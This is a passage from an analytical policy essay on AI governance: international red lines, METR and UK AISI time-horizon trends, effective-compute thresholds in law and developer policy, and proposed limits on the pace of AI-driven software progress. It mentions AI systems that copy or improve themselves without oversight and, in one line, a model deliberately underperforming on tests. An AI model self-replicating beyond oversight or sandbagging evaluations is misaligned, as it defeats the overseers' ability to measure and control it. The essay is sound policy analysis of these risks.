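The 2°C target has lasted as a statement of what governments want, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 kept it in the form "well below 2°C", but it has done much less to change what they do. Barrett and Dannenberg call it a paradox that countries agree on a collective goal to reduce the risk of catastrophe and then act as if they were blind to that risk. Part of the reason is that the temperature depends on everyone's emissions, so no single country can cross the line and there is nobody in particular to punish, whereas an army that uses gas has plainly broken the rule. A limit on what any one AI model may do is closer to the ban on gas in this respect, because each model has a developer.

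### Red lines for AI

In 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed several red lines. One would restrict AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without human oversight. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* puts the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous tests or mathematical proofs. It also calls for developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

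The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* followed in September 2025, at the opening of the UN General Assembly. It urged governments to agree on red lines and have them in operation, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The organisers, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, give examples of red lines but don't endorse any specific one.

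Some of the examples pass Schelling's test better than others. A ban on giving AI systems authority to launch nuclear weapons is as simple as "no gas". The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of such decisions, although this was an easy concession if neither wanted to give AI that control. Another example would prohibit the uncontrolled release of AI agents that find and exploit unknown software flaws at a rate that "systematically outpaces defensive patching cycles". This is a "some gas" rule because it leaves open whose patching counts and how long it must be outpaced. A ban on systems that can "significantly" improve themselves without permission is similarly vague, especially as developers already use AI to help build its successors.

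By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a set of red lines. The campaign's plan was more modest than its headline demand, ending with a UN resolution or ministerial statement that would only start treaty negotiations. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for international red lines on 7 September (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, the leaders of Finland and Norway launched a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models. Its main proposal is to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (Asianet Newsable, 2026, *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland*). Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) counts 22 leaders in support, without the United States or China,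 and notes that the call doesn't specify the thresholds.

The next attempt involved the industry more closely but still set no red line. On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration in Paris (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Developers promised to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training, and the signatories promised to share warnings of serious incidents. The text names no capability or behaviour that would require a shutdown. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, 2026).

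On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop a "principles-based" framework for AI risk "within the next year", according to The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Such a framework differs from a red line, and its deadline is a year later than the campaign's.

Military AI shows how hard it is to get countries to agree on a red line, even a popular one. Many countries want binding rules on weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to keep talking until 2028. The forum decides by consensus, so any country can block a deal. At a summit on military AI in February, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed 20 non-binding principles, and neither the United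 States nor China did. About 60 countries, including the United States, had backed a milder document in 2024, and an adviser to the process said that some were uncomfortable with endorsing more concrete policies. The Dutch defence minister said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma", according to InfoCom's *Οι μεγάλες δυνάμεις απορρίπτουν τη συμφωνία για τα αυτόνομα όπλα* (2026).

Precision makes a line easier to enforce, but it also gives each government something definite to refuse. The most powerful states have the most to give up, and Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that the United States has told the UN Security Council it opposes a global regulator. Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's Global Digital Compact, recalls in Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN* that some developing countries asked whether "safety"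 was a way to deny them the technology. These countries may see a red line as a barrier, however conspicuous it is.

### Objections to arbitrary lines

A developer can stop just short of a line and still get most of the benefit of crossing it. If the rule bans a model that completes a harmful task half the time, a company can release one that succeeds 49% of the time, and its rivals can do the same. Schelling would choose a line that leaves little room for small steps, such as "no gas." That works for banning some uses of AI, such as launching nuclear weapons, but abilities mostly come in degrees. Negotiators can instead place the line well below the suspected danger, so that models just under it are still fairly safe, but they then have to persuade developers to give up useful systems that would probably have done no harm.

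People may also assume that everything below the line is safe, as Knutti and colleagues say the public did with 2°C. IDAIS's burden of proof would partly address this, because a developer would have to make a case for safety rather than point to a number. But it can't help with dangers that nobody thought to set a line for. A red line is a minimum rule, so governments would still need ordinary safety regulation below it.

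Verification is a harder problem. Soldiers notice a gas attack, but a model that can copy itself to other computers may look the same from outside the laboratory as one that can't. The Global Call suggests an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and notes that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles. It also cites the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, but that treaty has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it. Software is easier to hide than a chemical plant, so the better candidates for a red line are probably things outsiders can observe, such as the release of a model or the amount of computing power used to train it, which some laws already use as a threshold.

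Finally, the people who drew a line can move it. Companies have already revised their own thresholds, and a government under pressure from industry could do the same. An international line should be harder to move, because many parties would have to agree and everyone would see it happen. But an arbitrary line is harder to replace than one based on evidence. Scientists can revise an evidence-based limit when the evidence changes, and the new limit will have a reason behind it too. If the main reason to respect a limit is that everyone else does, moving it once makes the next move easier to imagine, and the parties have to find a new line that they all expect each other to respect.

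### Could a growth rate be a focal point?

A growth rate can coordinate people's expectations. Many central banks aim for inflation of 2% a year, though economists still argue about whether 3% would be better. The exact number matters less than whether firms and unions expect the bank to act on it, and speed limits work for similar reasons.

In both cases, people accept the measurement. A statistics office publishes inflation every month from a known basket of goods, and a speedometer shows a car's speed instantly. A limit on the pace of AI would need agreement on the measure, the period and the earlier rate used for comparison. The same kind of questions made "some gas" unworkable, and a developer who disliked the result could usually find a different chart to dispute it.

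Some rates of progress stand out more than others. The most obvious is zero, which amounts to a pause. Another is double the earlier pace, which Anthropic has already chosen as its own rate threshold (two years of progress in one). That number is easy to remember, but rivals would also have to believe the measurement, which currently depends heavily on Anthropic's internal data.

It also matters whose rate the line refers to. If it covers the whole field, it has the same weakness as the 2°C target, because everyone contributes to the total and nobody in particular has broken the rule. If it covers each developer separately, a company that starts behind could break it just by catching up. A rate could become a focal point if a trusted body regularly published an agreed figure and each developer knew what it had to do when the figure rose too high. Until then, a line against a visible act,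 such as releasing a model without outside tests, is easier for rivals to recognise and respond to.

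## The case for tracking trends: how fast task horizons double

Governments that agreed on a red line would still want to know how soon a developer was likely to reach it. Suppose the line is a time horizon of 167 hours, about a working month. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had a horizon of 2.4 seconds. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026. A yes-or-no test would show only that both models fall short, although the later model has covered about 14 of the 18 doublings between GPT-2 and the line.

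Every new model adds a point to the trend, even if it is nowhere near dangerous, so forecasters have evidence long before a model crosses a threshold. They can estimate the time left from the slope. A lasting change in the slope probably means that something about how companies build AI has changed, which no test of a single model would reveal. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Anthropic, whose models' test scores began to climb about twice as fast around October 2025.

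Ordinary benchmarks rarely stay useful long enough to show such a change. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that AI systems master most tests soon after researchers introduce them, and that nobody can forecast how much later models will score because tests hard enough for them don't exist yet. Measuring tasks by how long they take humans avoids this problem.

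The doubling rate may also carry over to other kinds of work better than the horizon itself does. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a similar method to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. So in a field where nobody has timed the tasks, people can guess how fast AI systems are improving even if they don't know how good the systems are now.

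### METR's series since 2019

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that the longest task horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster in 2024. In January 2026, METR published a revised task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14 in the first suite. METR remeasured 14 models with it, but not GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which would have needed different software around them. The series below therefore combines first-suite results for those three, as reproduced on the course page *AI Doubling Rate*, with newer results for the rest.

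| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2.4 seconds |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 8.9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

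From the first row to the last is about 14 doublings in seven years, or one every six months on average. But the pace was uneven, so the estimate depends on the fitting window, meaning the period whose models the researcher includes when fitting the line. METR's January results gave these doubling times:

| Models included | First suite | Revised suite | Yearly growth at the revised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
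| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The two suites agree on the full period partly because they share results for the oldest models. They differ on the later periods because the new tasks lowered the estimates near the start of the trend line and raised those near its end. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% from 2 hours and 17 minutes on the first suite. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. It considers the revised suite better overall, although people had completed only 5 of its 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the lengths of the rest.

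In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted each model's success curve. Its software had applied a small penalty to large values of *β*, the steepness of the curve, which made every curve a little too shallow. For strong models, the shallower curve crossed 50% at a longer task length, which overstated the horizon. The correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and left Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes.

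The correction implies that the January doubling times are slightly too short, since the error had raised the newest models' estimated task horizons most. But the effect on the overall trend is small, because a 20% cut removes only a third of a doubling, and at the 89-day rate there are about eight doublings in two years.

METR's latest revision followed on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by the news site The Information that the horizon is still doubling about every 3.6 months. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

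### The UK's cyber series

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, separately tracks time horizons on hacking tasks. These tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a target system, for example by working out how a program operates without seeing its source code. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports horizons at 80% success, so the 16-minute horizon of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 means that it would succeed at 80% of tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes.

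AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others. It limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. The limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do. Without it, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the cyber horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Over a year, the horizon would grow a little less than threefold at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the later one. AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI says it is unclear whether they belong to a new, faster trend or are an isolated jump.

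One unusual model could produce a misleading slope, so AISI recalculated its pre-Mythos estimate with each model left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also applied its 80% standard to METR's software results from late 2024 onwards and got 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. The agreement is encouraging because each organisation wrote its own tasks, though software and hacking are related skills and both organisations tested many of the same models.

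AISI's results also show that progress can occur between releases. After testing one version of Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that completed both of its cyber ranges, which are simulated attacks on small company networks. No model had completed the second range before. A series with one point per model name would not show an improvement like this.

### Why the window changes the message

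A line fitted from 2019 averages several slow years with a few fast ones. If the field really did change around 2024, that average describes neither period, and it understates the current pace. A line fitted from 2024 avoids this problem, but it uses fewer models, so each one has more influence. METR's January table gives a range of uncertainty of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023 but no range for the trend since 2024. (Whether the shortening is statistically secure is a question in its own right.)

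Doubling times measured over very short windows can change substantially within a week. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and METR estimated its horizon at 94 minutes on its first task suite. On 19 November, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which has a horizon of 173 minutes in METR's January table (METR's first estimate was 162). The doubling time between those two models was about 247 days, slower than the trend since 2019. On 24 November, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which has a horizon of 289 minutes on the same suite. The doubling time from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5 was 137 days.

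People can pick the shortest doubling time to sound alarmed or the longest to sound calm. It is better to start a window at a date when something happened that forecasters would expect to change the pace. AISI starts its series in late 2024 because reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, appeared then. This choice seems fair to me because the reason for it doesn't depend on how steep the line turns out to be.

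Knowing what caused a fast pace also helps forecasters judge whether it will last. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January revision, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of spending on computing power. (In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks.) A company can multiply a small budget by moving money from larger ones, but once that budget is a large share of the total, it can't keep growing faster than the total. METR's 3.6-month figure from November suggests that growth had not slowed sharply by then, but the prediction extends through 2027.

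### Forecasting when a model will cross a line

A forecaster can date the crossing of a line with the same arithmetic that gave the warning time, as long as the doubling time *D* stays constant:

$$\text{time to the line} = D \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{\text{line}}{\text{current horizon}}\right)$$

Start with Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours and take the line to be 167 hours. The line is 13.9 times the current horizon, and log₂(13.9) is 3.8, so the horizon has to double 3.8 times. Counted from the model's release in early February 2026, the three rates give these dates:

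| Window used for the rate | Doubling time | Time to 167 hours | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 745 days | February 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 498 days | June 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 338 days | January 2027 |

The choice of window moves the date by more than a year. A company that needed 18 months to make its models harder to steal would have enough time only at the slowest of the three rates.

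The November results put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at "about a working week", or about 40 hours. OpenAI began releasing the model on 3 September, 210 days after Claude Opus 4.6. The three rates predict horizons of about 25, 36 and 62 hours by that date, from slowest to fastest, so the estimate from 2023 came closest. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its suite in between and "about a working week" is a round figure. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 40 hours, it would reach 167 hours around the middle of April 2027.

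The table gives single dates, but the starting point is very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At the 131-day rate, a true horizon of 5 hours would put the line 663 days away, and one of 66 hours would put it 175 days away. The interval is so wide because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left METR with little evidence of what the model couldn't do. When METR analyzed its own method, it found that leaving out the tasks that anyone can read online lowers the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because the model did very well on a handful of them.

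In a January post on the limits of METR's method, one of the original paper's main authors says that many people overstate how precise the measurements are (METR, 2026). An error common to all the horizons shifts the forecast date by a fixed number of doublings, but an error in the doubling time matters more the further away the threshold is, which is why the three dates in the table are so far apart.

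The forecast is also for a model that fails half the time. By METR's figures, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at 80% success is only about 70 minutes. Reaching 167 hours from there would take 7.2 doublings, or between 637 and 1,404 days at the same three rates. A model that could do a month's work with 80% success would then arrive between November 2027 and December 2029.

This calculation assumes that the 50% and 80% horizons double at the same pace. Their long-run trends are very similar in METR's running results, but individual models can depart from them. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR's first measurement of Claude Opus 4.5 put its 50% horizon at a record 4 hours and 49 minutes. But its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about the same as older models'.

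The forecast assumes above all that the rate holds. Kwa and colleagues found that an exponential curve fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But a good fit to the past doesn't rule out a later change, and the forecast spans 3.8 doublings, which leaves plenty of time for one. The forecast also depends on how well the tasks represent real work. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so a month-long horizon on tasks that a computer can mark may overstate what a model can do in research.

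### When does anyone have to act?

The main objection to trend tracking is that a trend doesn't oblige anyone to act at a particular point. AISI says its results don't show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold. In September, METR (2026) assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but said its work was not meant to verify compliance with any threshold in the company's policies. Officials and executives could accept both assessments and change nothing without breaking a commitment.

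Publishing a trend may even encourage the race that worries its authors, because a steep line gives investors a reason to put in more money. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to beat each other's scores on METR's chart, and that Wall Street investors study it closely.

People who track trends can reply that preparation has to begin before a model crosses a threshold, and that they need an estimate of the pace of progress to know when to begin. AISI says it tracks the rate of progress to inform how governments prepare, and it works with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which has published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities. A defender who waited for a model to cross a threshold would have to look for vulnerabilities afterwards, when attackers might already be using the model.

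A trend can also produce a definite starting point if somebody supplies the line and the time that the safeguards will take. If that time is *L*, work should begin when the horizon reaches

$$\text{line} \times 2^{-L/D}$$

Suppose the safeguards take a year and the threshold is again 167 hours. If the task horizon doubles every 196 days, work has to start when the best model reaches 46 hours. If it doubles every 131 days, work has to start at 24 hours, and if it doubles every 89 days, at just under 10 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 was already past the 10-hour mark when Anthropic released it, with a horizon of 12 hours.

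I think this answers much of the objection, but it relies on a fixed threshold, and someone still has to commit to the starting point. A company that finds 10 hours inconvenient can choose a longer window and get 46. A duty to report would at least let outsiders do their own calculation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) argues that governments should require AI laboratories to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up AI development, and it includes some of OpenAI's own measurements. From March to October, the estimated success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If companies also announced in advance which window, tasks and success rate they would use, they would find it harder to pick a convenient trend after seeing the results.

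## Effective compute: tracking the inputs to progress

Forecasters can measure a model's time horizon only once the model exists, but companies order chips and build data centres long before they train anything on them. Forecasters who track compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, might therefore see a change in the pace of progress before it appears in test results.

Developers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the number of operations used in training by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. If a company trains its new model with five times as many operations as its last one, using methods that are three times as efficient, its effective compute has grown fifteenfold. The new model should perform about as well as one trained by the old methods with fifteen times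 as many operations as the last one used.

### How fast the inputs are growing

The number of operations is the easier part to estimate. Epoch AI finds that the number used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same growth rate and notes that, if it continued until 2030, developers could train models with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today.

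Efficiency is harder, because researchers can't count it and have to infer it from how well models perform. Ho and colleagues did this with the capability scores from their index, using the equation

$$\text{capability} = k \ln F + b$$

Here *F* is the number of operations used to train a model, *k* is how much capability a developer gains from extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the developer's methods. The researchers first estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in a family differ in size but share a training recipe, so compute should explain the differences between them. The researchers then used the average *k*, 0.168, to work out *b* for the strongest models of each period, and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same gain from compute alone would take exp(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as many operations, so by this estimate efficiency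 improves about sixfold a year.

The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from no improvement to fiftyfold, mostly because *k* is in the exponent. For example, a yearly gain of 0.3 in *b* implies a 4.5-fold improvement in efficiency if *k* is 0.20, as in the Llama 2 family, but a twelvefold improvement if *k* is 0.12, as in Llama 3.1.

Other estimates are closer to threefold. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) get 3.5-fold in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, and Anthropic used 2.8 in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Part of the gap may come from different definitions. Anthropic added a separate factor of three, which it called an informal estimate, for improvements made after the main training run. Multiplied together, the two factors come to 8.4, more than Ho and colleagues' sixfold. Ho and colleagues' method counts as efficiency any gain that extra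 training compute doesn't explain, which presumably includes some of the benefit of letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

The estimate also depends on which models are included. When Ho and colleagues looked at the most compute-efficient models instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

The scale of the training run may matter even more. An earlier study estimated that efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure how much each contributed. Those innovations and others from the literature could account for less than a hundredfold gain at that scale, or at most about 1.5-fold a year. Further experiments in the paper suggest that some algorithms save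 far more compute in large training runs than in small ones. If so, the rate of efficiency progress depends on scale, and any estimate should state the scale it applies to.

The highest figures describe catch-up progress, which is how much cheaper it becomes to match a model that already exists. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. Both cheaper chips and better methods contribute to this fall. A company that is catching up can skip the experiments that didn't work for the leader and can train on the leader's output, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has said that the Chinese company MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). A count of MiniMax's own operations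 leaves out the compute that trained Claude, so MiniMax's methods look more efficient than they are. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason.

These disagreements affect forecasts of takeoff. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) simulated whether AI research could accelerate itself without extra chips or people. It did in 49% of simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove more of the uncertainty than learning everything else in his model combined.

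### Effective compute as a trigger for testing

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency three- to sixfold, effective compute grows 15- to 30-fold. Anthropic's 2025 policy used growth of this kind to decide when to test. The company had to run its full set of dangerous-capability tests on a model with at least four times the effective compute of the last model it had fully tested. It also had to run them once six months of improvements in prompting, fine-tuning and similar techniques had built up. At a yearly growth factor of *g*, a fourfold rise takes

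$$\frac{\ln 4}{\ln g}\ \text{years}$$

which is about six months at 15-fold growth and five months at 30-fold. The compute trigger would therefore have added little to the calendar. It comes first only if effective compute grows more than 16-fold a year, because that is what two fourfold rises in a year amount to. The calendar had been stricter before October 2024, when Anthropic lengthened the interval from three months to six because the shorter one had led to rushed testing.

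A trigger like this still protects against surprises, such as a developer making a hundredfold jump in two months, which a six-month calendar would miss. The same policy also used effective compute as a limit on training. If a model needed stronger security than Anthropic had in place, the company would pause training on any new model that reached the same level of effective compute.

Anthropic could not measure effective compute directly. It defined a fourfold increase as the improvement on relevant tasks that four times the training compute would have produced, so staff had to test a model at least roughly to determine whether it needed full testing. The company called the measurement an open research question and said it might replace the metric.

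Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not use compute to determine when the company must report on risk. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, and a separate analysis whenever it releases a model it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. A footnote uses scaling by a given factor to illustrate what doubling the rate of progress would mean. The company's judgement has replaced a numerical trigger, though outsiders could never have checked the number because it depended on Anthropic's internal data.

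### Fixed compute lines in law

Lawmakers have instead set thresholds in raw operations, with no adjustment for efficiency. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶. A developer plans the size of a training run, so it knows before it starts whether the law will apply. Neither half-hearted testing by the developer nor deliberate underperformance by the model can lower the count.

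The weakness of a fixed line is that the same capability needs fewer operations every year. If efficiency improves by a factor of *a* each year, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need

$$\frac{10^{26}}{a^{t}}$$

operations after *t* years. At the three central estimates, the erosion looks like this:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after two years | Time until the capability needs less than 10²⁵ |
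|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 15 months |
| 9-fold | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 13 months |

So a model that only just falls under the Californian law today could have an equally capable successor in a little over two years that falls under neither that law nor the EU's presumption. Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 points a year to the capability of a model trained with a fixed amount of compute. A developer that always stayed just below a legal compute threshold could therefore improve its models each year by about half the 0.56-point gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

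A fixed compute threshold also becomes stricter for companies that follow the leaders. Grok 4 was trained with five times as many operations as the American threshold and fifty times as many as the European one. If a smaller developer's training compute also grows fivefold a year, it will increase tenfold in about 17 months, and the developer may cross a threshold with a model that no longer causes concern.

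Legislators could lower the threshold every year to keep up with efficiency, but they would have to agree on how fast to lower it. After two years, a threshold based on the threefold estimate would be four times as high as one based on the sixfold estimate. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, efficiency gains would also shrink as the threshold fell, and a formula based on the largest models would be too strict for small ones. A compute threshold seems to me useful mainly as an easily applied first filter for deciding which models developers must test, and a poor measure of how dangerous those models are.

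### Do inputs give an earlier warning?

The best evidence that growth in computing power can be seen in advance comes from data centre construction, which Epoch AI tracks through satellite images and building permits. OpenAI has disclosed the power capacity of the data centres it rents, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's newsletter *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) combined these figures with the efficiency of each generation of chips, and estimated that OpenAI's total computing power had grown about fourfold a year. It expected roughly the same growth in 2026, based on spending plans and capacity forecasts. The newsletter was published in May, so its estimate for the year was public before most of the chips were running.

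Working out how much compute a company will use for its next model is much harder than counting its chips. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about 10% went on the final training runs of models it released. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. These are shares of spending, and final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations because experiments often leave chips idle. A legal threshold that applies to each model leaves out most of this activity, and a company can reallocate its chips without building anything visible by satellite.

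Companies also publish less than they used to. Epoch AI says it has limited data on the training compute of closed models since early 2025. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the fivefold trend in training runs has continued, even if they know how many chips a company has.

The most serious problem is that capability progress can speed up when compute growth doesn't. *METR Time Horizons* argues that time horizons have doubled faster since 2024 because companies expanded reinforcement learning, while their compute costs grew no faster than before. METR has since found that compute did not cause the later acceleration at Anthropic either. Tracking only chips and training runs would have given no warning of either acceleration. Letting a model work longer on each answer also improves its results without adding to training compute.

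Because researchers can estimate efficiency only after they have tested the models, adding it to the calculation makes effective compute partly a measure of output and doesn't restore the early warning. Forecasters can see only the chip supply a year ahead, so they get good notice of a large build-out but none of a new training method.

### Forecasts of a slowdown

If chips drive progress, a shortage of them should slow it. Whitfill and colleagues turned this idea into a forecast in November 2025. In their model, a longer time horizon comes from more effective training compute, and better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. A company that buys chips more slowly therefore loses twice. If *γ* is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more effective compute, and *r* is the percentage rise in efficiency from 1% more experimental compute, then

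$$\text{growth of horizon} = \gamma\,(1+r) \times \text{growth of compute}$$

with both growth rates on a log scale. Suppose compute grows fourfold a year and the horizon doubles every seven months. If compute growth falls to twofold, which is half as fast on a log scale, the horizon doubles every 14 months.

The formula requires *γ* to stay constant. Whitfill and colleagues checked this in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and found that the horizon rose with compute in roughly the same proportion across about four orders of magnitude. The relationship flattened somewhat for the largest models, and they don't treat the evidence as decisive. They then applied the formula to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. Under those projections, a model with a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80% success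 the delay is seven years.

Epoch AI identifies an earlier limit. Some of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs, whose length has increased by a factor of about 1.4 a year. Runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, and on current trends developers will reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced this source of growth, a fivefold yearly rise in training compute would slow to about 3.6-fold. Developers could respond by training on more chips at once.

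OpenAI and Anthropic may also run out of chips to buy. Epoch AI's newsletter estimates that together they had 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% within five years. After that, they could not grow much faster than the industry. Keeping up fourfold growth would then require the industry to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion.

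The slowdown has not happened so far. The latest doubling time is 3.6 months, about half the figure Whitfill and colleagues used in their forecast. At that rate, a one-month horizon would arrive in 2027, earlier than they forecast even without a slowdown. Their main prediction is still untested because it concerns the years after 2028. But horizons have recently grown faster relative to compute than a constant ratio implies, so the ratio is a less reliable guide to those years than it seemed in 2025.

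The forecast by Whitfill and colleagues may be most useful if it turns out to be wrong. They assume that a shortage of compute, rather than of researchers, limits algorithmic progress, which rules out a takeoff driven by software alone. If compute growth falls and horizons keep doubling every few months, that assumption will be in doubt, and forecasters will have a reason to ask how much of the research AI systems are doing.

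## Setting a limit on the pace itself

Like a capability threshold, a rate threshold is set in advance and determines when a company should respond, but it is based on the speed of progress. Its main purpose is to catch the start of a takeoff.

### Danger at three times the old pace

Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a rough note from a research institute that studies the arrival of very advanced AI, proposes setting the danger line at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. Software progress means everything that improves AI without more chips, such as better training algorithms, data and prompting. If the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability used to halve every year, it would now halve every four months and fall to an eighth in a year. Forethought compares this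 to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without extra training compute. It thinks AI would probably have to automate more than three quarters of research tasks to have that effect.

Software is a particular worry partly because the need for chips currently slows the race between companies. A company that wants more chips has to wait for the next generation or find investors, and its rivals can see roughly how many it has. If a company could get far ahead through software alone, its rivals could never be sure that it hadn't, and they might cut corners to keep up.

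A company needs to act before it reaches the danger line, so Forethought puts an early warning at double the old pace. The warning triggers when a company makes three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. The long window makes it less likely that one lucky discovery will trigger it. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth of progress in six months is enough. The company should measure its progress every two months, and pause development when the warning triggers unless it already has strong protections. If it doesn't know the cause, it should still pause while it finds out.

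Forethought acknowledges that this warning fails if the acceleration is sudden, and some arithmetic shows how badly. Suppose the pace jumps overnight to *k* times its old level. After *x* months, the last 18 months contain *kx* + (18 − *x*) months' worth of progress at the old pace. That total reaches 36 when

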